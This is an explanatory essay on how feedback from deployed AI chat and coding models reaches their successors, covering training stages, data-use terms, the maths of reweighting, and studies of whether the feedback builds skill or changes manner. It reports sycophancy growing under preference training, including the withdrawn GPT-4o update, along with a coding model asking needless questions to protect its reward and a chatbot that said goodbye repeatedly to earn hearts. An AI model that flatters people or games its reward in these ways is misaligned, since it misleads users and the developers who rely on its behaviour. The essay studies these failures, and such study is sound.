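# Whether feedback from deployed AI models builds skill in their successors or mainly shifts style and values

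## What deployment feedback is and how it reaches the next model

Companies that run AI chat models keep records of how people use them and train later models partly on those records. The records include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, complaints users type after a bad answer, code that programmers accepted, and the models' own answers. A deployment signal is any information from real use that a developer later puts into training. A successor is any model that learns from an earlier model's deployment signals, whether it is a patched version made a few hours later or a new generation.

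Developers tell users that these signals make later models more skilled. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told consumers that sharing their chats would help later models "improve at skills like coding, analysis, and reasoning". OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that training on ChatGPT users' content makes its models more accurate and more capable in general. But OpenAI's own history lends some support to the rival view that the signals mostly change how a model talks and what it favours. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company described its five major updates to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, as focused on personality and helpfulness, and explained why it had just withdrawn an update that made the model flatter people.

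The dispute bears on the continual-learning objection to large claims about AI. People get better at a job by doing it, but a released model's weights (the numbers set during training) do not change with use, so it loses whatever it worked out in one session by the next. According to the objection, such a model will not improve at a job as a new employee does, however well it does on tests.

If a developer can pool the experience of millions of sessions and train a successor on it, deployment leads to lasting improvement from one model to the next, though not within a single model. This argument fails if the successor mostly learns to be more charming rather than more skilled.

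### How a chat model is made

In pretraining, the first stage, developers have the model repeatedly guess the next word in a huge body of text and adjust its weights to improve the guesses. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", where "right", "around" and "back" would all fit. Developers now file public summaries of their training data under a template that the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text for that model at more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives the same range for Claude Opus 5.

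Deployment data can enter pretraining as more text. Both companies report training on user interactions, though neither says at which stage. Some deployment data probably also comes back by accident, because OpenAI's crawler collected web pages until about May 2026, and by then people had posted many chatbot answers online.

A pretrained model continues text but does not yet reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer them by training it to reproduce chosen example answers. OpenAI describes these examples as ideal responses written by humans or existing models. A real conversation becomes material for this stage when someone corrects the model's response. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the accompanying help pages, human reviewers read a subset of chats with Google's assistant, Gemini, assess whether the responses were low-quality, inaccurate or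 harmful, and suggest better ones.

In preference training, people, or a model standing in for them, pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers commonly train a scoring model to predict these choices, then train the chat model to give answers that score highly. A user who chooses between two answers on the screen supplies the same kind of comparison.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, something scores them, and an update makes answers with high scores, or rewards, more likely. Much preference training is reinforcement learning in which the learned judge supplies the score, so the two stages overlap. OpenAI combines many rewards, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec (its published document on how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The relative weights of these rewards shape the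 model's behaviour. The update works the same way whether a reward comes from a program that checks arithmetic or from thumbs-up clicks, so whether the model learns arithmetic or manners depends on what the reward tracks.

User feedback can also shape the next model without being used in training. Before a launch, OpenAI tests the candidate model on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A candidate that users like is more likely to be released, so even a developer that never trained on user feedback would still be selecting for what users enjoy.

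### Four routes from use to training

Ratings and engagement are the easiest signals to collect. A thumbs-up is one bit of information, but the company also gets the conversation around it. OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, and Anthropic, according to *Is my data used for model training?*, stores it for up to five years. Users often rate a response seconds after reading it, based on what they see on the screen. Usage patterns don't include a judgement, so somebody at the company has to decide which patterns count as satisfaction. OpenAI considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong, but concedes that user feedback sometimes favours the more agreeable answer.

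Users' follow-up messages carry more detail. In an ordinary conversation recorded by the developer, a user may report an error message, repeat an instruction or ask for a plainer version. To turn such replies into a training signal, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used the model being trained. They showed it the user's follow-up and computed how likely each word of its original answer had now become. Training penalizes words that became less likely and reinforces words that became more likely. In one of their examples, a user asks for YES or NO only, the model adds a short sentence after its "YES", and the user complains. The model's own interpretation of the complaint determines which words training penalizes.

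Developers can collect firmer feedback when a model's work leaves a product behind, such as code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' responses to Composer, the coding model in its code editor, into rewards and ships a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor tracks, among other things, whether the model's edits persist in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. GitHub says the data it may collect from Copilot, its assistant that suggests code as people type, includes outputs that users accepted or modified. A compiler or test suite can judge part of such work, since code either runs or fails. The programmer judges the rest by keeping or undoing it, and may keep code with an unnoticed fault.

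The models' own outputs can also become training text. OpenAI used GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 to generate synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, along with specialised internal and third-party models that can write examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety. Anthropic reports using synthetic data from models it has not put on the market, and says it may also train on data from its employees' use of internal-only versions. Text that a model writes for a training set is not strictly a record of use, but it belongs with the other routes because it passes habits and skills from one model to the next in the same way as logged answers do. Users need never see this text, so any checking falls to the developer's filters, checkers and staff. If they don't check a piece of text, the successor learns from it as the older model wrote it.

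### Which conversations developers may use

The terms differ by product and change often. The table gives the developers' own rules for individual users. Cursor's rules come from its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, and GitHub's rules on stored code come from its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026).

| Developer and product | Rule for individual users | What stays out | Date of terms |
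|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT, Codex | Trains unless the user opts out | Temporary Chats; business products and the API, unless the customer opts in | OpenAI dated one version 13 March 2026 and has since revised it |
| Anthropic: Claude, Claude Code | Trains if the user allows it; new users choose at sign-up | Incognito chats; commercial products and the API | 28 August 2025 |
| Google: Gemini Apps | Trains while the Keep Activity setting is on | Temporary chats; work and school accounts may have other terms | 29 June and 10 August 2026 |
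| GitHub: Copilot Free, Pro, Pro+ | Trains unless the user opts out | Business and Enterprise plans; private code in storage | In force from 24 April 2026 |
| Cursor: code editor | May train if Privacy Mode is off | All customer data while Privacy Mode is on | Undated |

Sending feedback can share chats despite these settings. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out rates a response with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may use the whole conversation for training. When a Gemini user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google also receives the last 24 hours of their chats. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting* explains that opting out doesn't remove a user's data from models already trained or from training runs already under way. Sources also describe Claude's default differently. AI Policy Log's *AI opt-out checker*, a tracker last updated on 2 December 2026, lists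 Claude among the 15 of 27 AI tools it counts as training on user data by default, while Anthropic describes a choice that each user makes.

Companies mostly keep their business customers' data out of training, so the usable data comes more from private chats and individual programmers than from the long professional jobs where a result is often easiest to check. Outsiders also cannot tell what share of the training data comes from users, because OpenAI and Anthropic break down its size only by type (text, images). User data does not always go to a direct descendant of the model that produced it. In its filing for Gemma 4, a separate family of models from Gemini, Google gives chats with Gemini Apps as an example of the user data it trains on.

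### Telling skill from manner

Capability, or skill, means success on tasks with a checkable result, such as writing a program that passes its tests or giving an answer that matches the key. Testers measure it by the pass rate, which has to cover tasks that were not in the training data. Style means an answer's length, tone, wording and persona. Testers can count words and headings, or ask judges which of two equally correct answers they prefer. Values are what a model's behaviour favours when aims conflict, so testers have to create a conflict to measure them. They might have a user proudly assert something false, in many different forms, and count how often the model corrects it. A model that usually goes along shows sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests.

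Alignment drift is an unintended change in a model's style or values across updates, away from what the developer specified. Detecting it takes both a specification and a test, and a developer can easily have only one. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and the company tested every candidate model on mathematics and coding, but its launch process had no test for sycophancy.

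Kleine Buening and colleagues report a training run that comes close to changing style alone. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on about 14,000 real conversations. Its score rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval, which uses a judge model to compare answers with those of a reference model and corrects for length. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across academic subjects, barely changed, from 58.1 to 58.0. But the judge may have been rewarding helpfulness as well as polish, and the model's score on a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The same training raised the MMLU-Pro score of a larger model, Qwen3-8B, from 62.5 to 63.3.

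Some behaviour, such as asking clarifying questions, is hard to classify as skill or a shift in style or values, however carefully one measures. When a request is ambiguous, a good question leads to better work, so knowing when to ask is part of competence. But Jackson and colleagues found that Composer was asking questions for another reason. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so a risky edit could lower the reward and a question could not. Training therefore pushed it towards asking, and the share of responses containing an edit began to fall until the team noticed and changed the reward. A single question would have looked the same in either case, so the rate of finished work was needed to distinguish competence from avoidance of risky edits.

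Format is even harder to classify as skill or style. IFEval, another benchmark that Kleine Buening and colleagues used, has a program check whether answers follow instructions about their form, and Qwen3-4B's score rose from 81.9 to 83.2. Because the result is checkable, this is by definition a gain in capability, though the program checks mostly presentation. Whether the gain matters depends on the job. A stray sentence around a block of data is only a minor flaw in a chat, but it is a failure if another program has to read the output.

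An update can also change when a model declines to answer. Suppose a model faces a hundred questions, knows the answers to sixty, and guesses on the other forty, getting ten right. An update then trains it to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. If the test counts only right answers, its score drops from 70 to 60. If the test also subtracts a point for each wrong answer, its score rises from 40 to 60. The model knows the subject equally well before and after the update. But this change in style also requires skill, because the model must recognize which forty answers it doesn't know. Without that skill, it would also decline to answer some of the sixty questions it could get right.

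Because of such cases, it is better to judge an update by its results than by how the behaviour looks. First, success should rise on held-out tasks, which are kept out of training and have results that somebody can check. Second, the rise should persist through later updates and add up over further rounds. A gain that fails the first test may still be a real improvement to users, but it is not evidence of skill. GitHub reports that training on data from Microsoft employees raised the rate at which programmers accept Copilot's suggestions in several languages. That is useful, but programmers may accept more suggestions because the suggestions look more familiar, even if they work no better.

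Comparing one public model with the next also cannot show whether user feedback raised the score, because a new generation usually brings more computing power, new data and new methods at the same time. A fair experiment would be to train the same model with and without the deployment data and compare the two.

How feedback accumulates also depends on how the successor is built. A new version of Composer starts from the previous version's weights, so it can keep a skill learned earlier the same day unless later training weakens it. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is neither a modification nor a fine-tune of an earlier model, so anything its predecessors learned from users had to reach it through stored data and text that those models wrote.

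## When feedback can teach a skill and when it can only change manner

The null case for learning from deployment is that use alone adds nothing, however much of it there is. If a developer saves a vast number of a chat model's answers and trains a successor on all of them, the result should, in theory, be the same model. Next-word training moves a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the training text, and here those frequencies are the model's own. Suppose the old model continues "Instead of turning left, she turned" with "around" 50% of the time, "right" 30% and "back" 20%. A large sample of its text contains the words in those proportions, and no other set of probabilities predicts the sample better. On average, the updates cancel out and the weights stay where they are.

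The outcome changes if the developer samples at a different temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more or less predictable. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares each probability before rescaling, which moves "around" from 50% to 66% and "back" from 20% to 11%. A successor trained on that sample learns the new probabilities, and after a second round at the same setting "around" reaches 87%. The model has become more predictable without learning anything about which way she turned. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even instead. Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024) proved in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* that unless enough outside data enters at each round, such a loop ends with a model that either repeats a small set of outputs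 or picks evenly from a large one. Rare answers can also vanish by chance because samples are finite. An answer that the model gives once in a thousand tries has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a thousand.

Training on unchecked outputs can still raise a test score. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-30B-Instruct write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then fine-tuned it on the results without running any of them. Its success rate on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark, rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. They changed the temperature and cut off unlikely words when sampling, so this was not quite the null case. They argue that code has places where only one word will do and places where several approaches would work, and that no single temperature suits both. Training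 on the trimmed samples reduced the model's variation in the first kind of place and preserved it in the second. Adjusting the original model's temperature never raised its score above 43.5%.

That is a gain in skill by the definition of capability used so far, since the benchmark checks whether each solution works. But nobody told the model which of its solutions were right, so the training can only have made better use of what it already had. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) also found a gain from unfiltered retraining in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*. Their model went from solving 52 block-stacking puzzles to solving 79, compared with 154 when they kept only valid solutions.

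To learn something it could not have worked out from its own habits, a model needs either a person or program to select among its answers, or text it did not write, such as an error message or a user's correction. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested selection alone. They trained a small image generator on 500 pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. Without a filter, its digits degenerated badly. When an outside verifier accepted or rejected each picture, the final digits looked about as sharp as those from a generator trained on 60,000 real pictures.

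Yi and colleagues also proved that, for the simpler task of fitting a linear equation to data, the loop converges on the verifier's answer, including any errors in it. A chat model that learns only from users' approval would likewise converge on what users consider a good answer.

### How selection changes the odds

Besides raising the reward, preference training usually keeps a model close to where it started. Developers express both aims as one quantity to maximize: the average reward, minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's. The solution has a simple form, which Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, set out:

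new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z

Here exp is the exponential function, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 100%. The developer chooses β. A large β keeps the model near its starting point, and halving β squares every answer's factor. The formula is right because the quantity to be maximized equals β log Z minus β times the divergence between the chosen probabilities and the formula's. The first term does not depend on the choice, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match, so the formula gives the best choice.

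The formula multiplies by the old probability, so an answer the model would never give stays at zero probability whatever its reward. An answer it gives once in a million tries needs a huge reward, or many rounds, to become common. Selection therefore makes a model reliable at things it can already do sometimes. The formula also applies to each question separately. Whether practice on one task helps with another depends on how the network generalizes, and only experiments on held-out tasks can settle that.

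The same formula applies even when nobody computes a reward. Midjourney, an image generator, produces four pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they like. JourneyDB, a training dataset, consists of these enlarged pictures. Ferbach and colleagues proved that if users choose from a large number of candidates and the next model learns only from their choices, each round multiplies a picture's probability by exp(reward), where the reward is a number representing the users' taste and Z rescales as before. Repeating this t times has the same effect as one run of preference training with β = 1/t, so the original model constrains the result less after each round. With only four pictures, one round cannot multiply any picture's probability by more than four.

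### Fine-tuning on accepted answers

Even more simply, many developers could fine-tune a successor on the answers that users kept. Corrêa and colleagues proved that this is reinforcement learning with an implicit yes/no reward.

The proof compares a REINFORCE update with supervised fine-tuning on accepted answers. REINFORCE, a basic method of reinforcement learning, takes the change in the weights that would make each answer more likely, multiplies it by the answer's reward, and averages over all the answers. If accepted answers have a reward of 1 and rejected answers a reward of 0, the rejected ones drop out of the sum, leaving the same changes that fine-tuning adds up. REINFORCE divides this sum by the number of all answers, while fine-tuning divides it by the number of accepted ones, so the two updates point in the same direction and differ only in length. If users accept 200 answers out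 of 1,000, the REINFORCE step is a fifth as long, and a developer can cancel that difference by changing the step size.

This holds for answers from the model in training. Stored chats also include answers from its predecessors, and Corrêa and colleagues extended the proof to such mixtures. In the extended proof, each older answer's weight depends on how likely the current model and the older one are to give it.

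In the reweighting formula, an answer's factor is its chance of acceptance. If users keep 60% of agreeable answers and 40% of blunt ones, a successor that fits the kept answers exactly will multiply the ratio of agreeable to blunt answers by 1.5. One user keeps code because it runs and another because it looks familiar, but both choices enter the training data as the same "yes". Corrêa and colleagues warn that an unstated reward like this could work against the rewards a developer writes for safety.

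### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, 60% of a model's answers are correct and 50% are agreeable. The agreeable answers are as likely to be correct as the rest. In each round of retraining, users' choices multiply the weight of agreeable answers by 1.5.

Suppose first that users cannot see whether an answer is correct. After five rounds, the weight of agreeable answers has grown from 1 to 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6, while the weight of plain answers is still 1. Agreeable answers make up 7.6/8.6, or 88%, of the total. Accuracy is still 60%, because correct and incorrect answers grew by the same factor.

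If users can tell which answers are correct, and each round also doubles the weight of correct answers, that weight grows 32-fold over five rounds. The odds of a correct answer go from 60:40 to 1,920:40, which raises accuracy to 98%. Agreeableness still reaches 88%.

The traits may not be independent, because agreeing with a user often means confirming the user's mistake. For example, 20% of the answers could be correct and agreeable, 40% correct and plain, 30% wrong and agreeable, and 10% wrong and plain. The totals would still be 60% correct and 50% agreeable, but most agreeable answers would be wrong.

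| What users reward | Relation between the traits | Correct after five rounds | Agreeable after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Independent | 60% | 88% |
| Agreeableness and correctness | Independent | 98% | 88% |
| Agreeableness | Agreeing often confirms an error | 45% | 88% |
| Agreeableness and correctness | Agreeing often confirms an error | 96% | 80% |

Feedback can therefore improve a model's skill and shift its manner at the same time. If users reward both accuracy and flattery, and the two are independent, a developer who measures only accuracy will find a large improvement and miss the shift in manner. Evidence that a model has become more flattering doesn't show that it has stopped learning, and evidence that it is learning doesn't show that its manner is unchanged.

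Accuracy falls only when users reward agreement, agreeable answers are more often wrong, and users can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Letting users see even a little of the outcome helps a good deal. In the case where accuracy falls to 45%, a factor of about 1.13 per round for correct answers, rather than 2, would be enough to keep accuracy at 60% after five rounds.

### When the judge cannot see the result

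The example depends on outcome visibility, meaning whether the person or program giving feedback can tell if the task was really done. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested its effect by changing only the check that selected games for training. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote complete video games from one-paragraph briefs, then was trained on the games that passed the check together with the original example games. The strict check launched each game in its engine and rejected it if the engine reported an error. The lenient check only opened and closed the project, and it let faulty scripts through. It accepted 887 of 888 games, of which only 73 launched without an error.

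The researchers then tested the model on types of game they had kept out of training. Before the experiment, 8.8% of its attempts launched cleanly. One round of training on 67 games that passed the strict check raised this to 13.6%. A round on 67 games that passed the lenient check left it at 8.6%, because 54 of those games were broken.

Judging by appearance would have had its own weakness. The benchmark's official score comes from a model that looks at the running game, and Zhou and colleagues report that an agent raised its art score to 1.8 times the original by replacing plain coloured shapes with ready-made pictures, while the game's code stayed the same. A user who rates an answer within seconds is in much the same position as that model.

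In a second experiment, on programming problems, Zhou and colleagues varied the filter's accuracy. Every training set contained 1,300 programs written by the model, but the share that passed all their tests differed. When every program passed, the success rate on held-out problems rose by 7.39 percentage points. When half passed, it rose by 3.59 points, and when a quarter passed, it rose by 1.89. The gain was close to proportional to the share of correct programs.

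The filter did much more harm by accepting wrong programs than by rejecting correct ones. Hiding three quarters of the correct programs for each problem changed the result by only 0.03 points, as long as enough remained to fill the training set. Letting wrong programs in lowered the result by 1.58 points in the corresponding test. If deployment works the same way, the many users who never rate anything matter less than the few who approve work with a hidden fault.

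The wrong programs in this experiment had nothing in common except that they failed. Responses that users approve by mistake are more likely to share a trait, such as sounding confident or agreeing with the user. Training on them would dilute the correct examples and also push the model towards that trait, so users' difficulty in spotting errors probably does more harm in ordinary chats than this experiment suggests.

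### How much a rating can carry

A yes/no verdict carries at most one bit of information, and usually less. If a share p of verdicts is positive, the average information in each one is its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this formula to find out which tasks a model learns most from. The entropy peaks at one bit when half the attempts succeed and falls to 0.54 bits when one in eight does. By the same formula, if users approve of 95% of answers, each verdict carries only 0.29 bits on average, because approval was nearly certain anyway.

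Common training methods have a model attempt the same task several times and learn from the contrast between attempts, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. At a success rate of one in eight, about a third of groups of eight fail completely. Zhu and colleagues steered tasks towards a 50% success rate by letting some attempts start partway through an earlier success or failure, which halved the training time Qwen3-14B needed on a software-repair benchmark. A chat user typically asks once and rates one answer, so there is no second attempt to compare it with.

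Written text carries far more information than a yes-or-no reward. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* compares training methods using a figure of about 3 bits of information per token in pretraining. At that rate, a 300-token answer written by a human expert could carry around 900 bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) discusses the puzzle of why reinforcement learning has been very successful when it may give a model only a single yes or no after hundreds of thousands of tokens of work.

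Part of the answer must be that a model needs little information to learn which of its existing abilities to use. In the video-game experiment, the 888 verdicts, 73 of them positive, carry at most about 360 bits. Training on games selected by those verdicts still raised the rate of clean launches by half, and training on just eight accepted games raised it from 8.8% to 11.3%.

A modest number of ratings could teach a model to agree with users more often, because every model can already agree and the ratings need to convey little information. Teaching a model how an unfamiliar programming library works requires much more information. Ratings could select the few lucky guesses that use the library correctly, but documentation or a user's explanation would teach it much faster. Ratings alone are therefore likely to change tone and general habits sooner than they add knowledge.

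### Why scale needs a shared objective

Even if each rating carries little information, a company with millions of users can pool them to reduce random error, as long as users reward the same thing. If each rater independently picks the correct one of two answers 55% of the time, the majority of 101 raters will be right about 84% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 raters 99.9% of the time. But if a common misconception lowers each rater's accuracy to 45%, pooling amplifies the error, and the majority of 1,001 will be wrong 99.9% of the time.

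Users may also want different things. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) analyses retraining under competing preferences. Its experiments include some with GPT-2, a small language model, in which simulated users disagree about length. When preferences compete, a model can settle into a lasting mixture that serves several tastes. This is a good result for length, where no answer is right for everybody, but it also means that adding users will not necessarily push the model further in one direction. *The Alignment Game*, by Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, adds the developer, who also filters outputs and may not share the public's preferences.

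Passing tests is much closer to a shared objective. Two programmers may disagree about comments and variable names, but both want the code to run, so evidence from one adds to evidence from the other.

### How a learned reward amplifies bias

Developers who train a scoring model on people's choices pass any shared bias on to it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training against such a score makes the bias grow. (RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common name for such training.)

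Their main theorem follows from the reweighting formula and applies to any trait an answer may have, such as agreeing with a user's false claim. The change in how often the trait appears equals the covariance between the trait and the factor exp(reward/β) across the old model's answers, divided by Z. The trait therefore becomes more common when answers that have it tend to have larger factors. In the worked example where agreeing often confirms an error, the factor is 1.5 for agreeable answers and 1 for plain ones. The factor's covariance with correctness is −0.05, and its average, which serves as Z, is 1.25. Dividing gives −0.04, which matches the fall in accuracy from 60% to 56% in the first round.

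Under light training, agreement with false claims rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under heavy training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can make agreement rise even when the average reward for agreeing is lower.

In the usual scoring model, the difference between two answers' rewards represents the log-odds that people prefer one to the other. If that model fits people's choices, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers depends on the average log-odds across pairs, not on how often each answer is preferred by a majority. Suppose that 60% of people prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, and 99% prefer the correction in the tenth. The average log-odds in favour of the agreeing answer is about −0.1, so light training would reduce agreement even though most people prefer the agreeing answer in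 nine of the ten pairs. A few errors that almost everyone notices can outweigh a widespread mild taste for flattery, which is another reason why it matters so much what users can see.

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated and scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of answers to choose from, the kept answer agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. A single reward model can therefore make a chat model more truthful on one subject and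 more sycophantic on another.

The theorem also implies that feedback hardly changes a model's answer to a question if the model almost always gives the same one, because there are almost no alternatives to reward. Firmly held knowledge therefore gives a model some protection against learning to give flattering answers instead.

Deployment may make the tilt worse than these tests suggest. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy grows more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Someone who believes a false claim is likely to prefer an answer that agrees with it, while an independent rater may know it is false. A thumbs-up from a ChatGPT or Claude user almost always comes from the person who wrote the prompt.

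Selecting among a model's answers can only amplify behavior that some of those answers already show. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), which cites this account, measured 13 versions of open models at stages from pretraining to release. Every pretrained model already shifted somewhat toward a claim placed in the prompt, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. When a user objected to a correct answer in conversation, pretrained models largely kept it, but every later version gave in more often, including versions that had been through supervised fine-tuning and no preference training. A reward that favors agreement can strengthen the habit of giving in to objections but cannot be its only origin.

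### Retraining that settles too early

Retraining on feedback can go wrong even when users are not biased or divided. *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) studies a simplified case in which the users and the AI have the same interests. Users adapt to the model, their prompts show only part of what they want, and the developer retrains "greedily", using whatever has worked best so far and never trying an alternative just to learn about it.

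Research has found that the feedback loop can settle on an outcome worse than the best available one, and that this has some chance of happening in every version of the problem. Too little exploration can cause it. Suppose an assistant can fix a common bug by method A, which works 60% of the time, or by method B, which works 80% of the time. There is a 4% chance that B fails on both of its first two tries. If the developer then trains the successor to use A, further use can't correct the mistake, because users never see B again.

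Banihashem and colleagues also found a range of cases in which the model ends up strictly worse than it began. Users adapt to each new model, so each update changes the user behaviour that the next model learns from. Shared interests and honest feedback therefore do not guarantee that the model will even keep its original quality.

One remedy is to keep pulling the model back towards a fixed starting point, or anchor. *NOVA* (2026) proves that retraining without an anchor can make a model stop giving an answer it once gave fairly regularly, before anyone has discovered the answer's value. With an anchor, the model keeps giving that answer. Training each generation afresh on a broad body of text, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-6 Astra, may serve as an anchor. A chain of updates like Composer's, each built on the last, has no anchor unless the developer adds one.

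## Ratings, votes and engagement

In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the rewards that train GPT-4o, released the updated model, and withdrew it within days. The same update also changed how the model used fresher data and memory (what ChatGPT keeps about a person between chats). Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Adding a second reward can weaken the first one's influence on a model. In an invented example, the primary reward scores a blunt, correct answer one point above a flattering one, while users' clicks score the flattering answer two points above the blunt one. If the primary reward counts for 80% of the total and the clicks for 20%, the blunt answer wins by 0.4 points. At 60% and 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

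The candidate then went through the usual checks. It generally did well on fixed test sets. In an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions, the few users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they worried more about tone and style than about flattery itself. OpenAI launched the update despite these concerns because users had reacted well.

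The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it measures how much users like a model, and a model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will probably pass.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

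OpenAI's early assessment was that each of the combined changes may have contributed. The company says that user feedback likely amplified the shift and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly. OpenAI's account includes no results for the same update without the clicks, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery the clicks caused. The company has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour even when the A/B tests look good.

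### Training a model to earn hearts

Meta ran a cleaner experiment with its Meta AI chatbot, whose users can leave a heart on a reply and do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, giving predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. The versions differed in no other way, and each answered at least a million live prompts.

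Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and by 28% at the higher one. Because hearts are rare, the 28% rise means about 28 more per 100,000 replies. The helpfulness score fell by 4% at the lower weight and by 16% at the higher one, and the safety score also fell. The helpfulness score comes from another scoring model, trained on annotators' choices, so the drop shows that annotators and users were rewarding different things, but not that the model got worse at tasks with a checkable answer.

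The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model also learned to say goodbye more often. People often leave a heart when they finish a chat, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.0% at the lower weight and 2.8% at the higher. At the higher weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still chatting.

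Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, while Cursor's coding model had come to ask too many. In both cases, the number of questions followed the reward rather than how much information the model needed.

When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The predictor was also accurate. Across ten models not trained to earn hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues recommend using it to screen new models, alongside separate checks on facts and safety. Problems began when the model was trained to maximize the predictor's score.

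### Engagement and the skills beside it

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer effort at Meta, where a team built 15 successive versions of a model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They aimed to increase engagement, which they split into breadth (roughly, how regularly people chat) and depth (how much people chat, counting only those who do). Of the eight versions that followed the public launch in July 2024, seven raised both measures in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some of the increase came from new features, such as letting characters make pictures on request, which added 1.7% to breadth.

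The main reward in this work came from a model trained on annotators' choices of the more engaging reply, not from users' behaviour. Meta also trained predictors of thumbs-ups and of whether a user would carry on chatting, but found them unsuitable as direct rewards. Users tend to give a thumbs-up to a concrete answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so the predictor learned to prefer wordy answers over clarifying questions. Thumbs-ups also cluster at the end of chats, among thanks and good wishes, so training on them teaches flattery. Some kinds of chat attract far more thumbs-ups than others, so a predictor can score well by recognizing the kind of chat and ignoring the reply. Meta kept two of these predictors, but only to help pick examples for supervised fine-tuning.

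Even the annotators' reward could be misleading. The reward model for user traffic scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, which was unusually high, while the one for internal traffic did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, breadth stayed flat and depth fell by 2.9%. Version 12 also used far more emojis. Afterwards, the team treated any win rate above 65% as a warning.

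Alongside the engagement work, Nie and colleagues reported benchmark scores for the seventh version, the last before launch. It scored below Meta's general-purpose Llama model of the same size on every test in the comparison.

| Test | General Llama 70B | Character model, version 7 |
|---|---|---|
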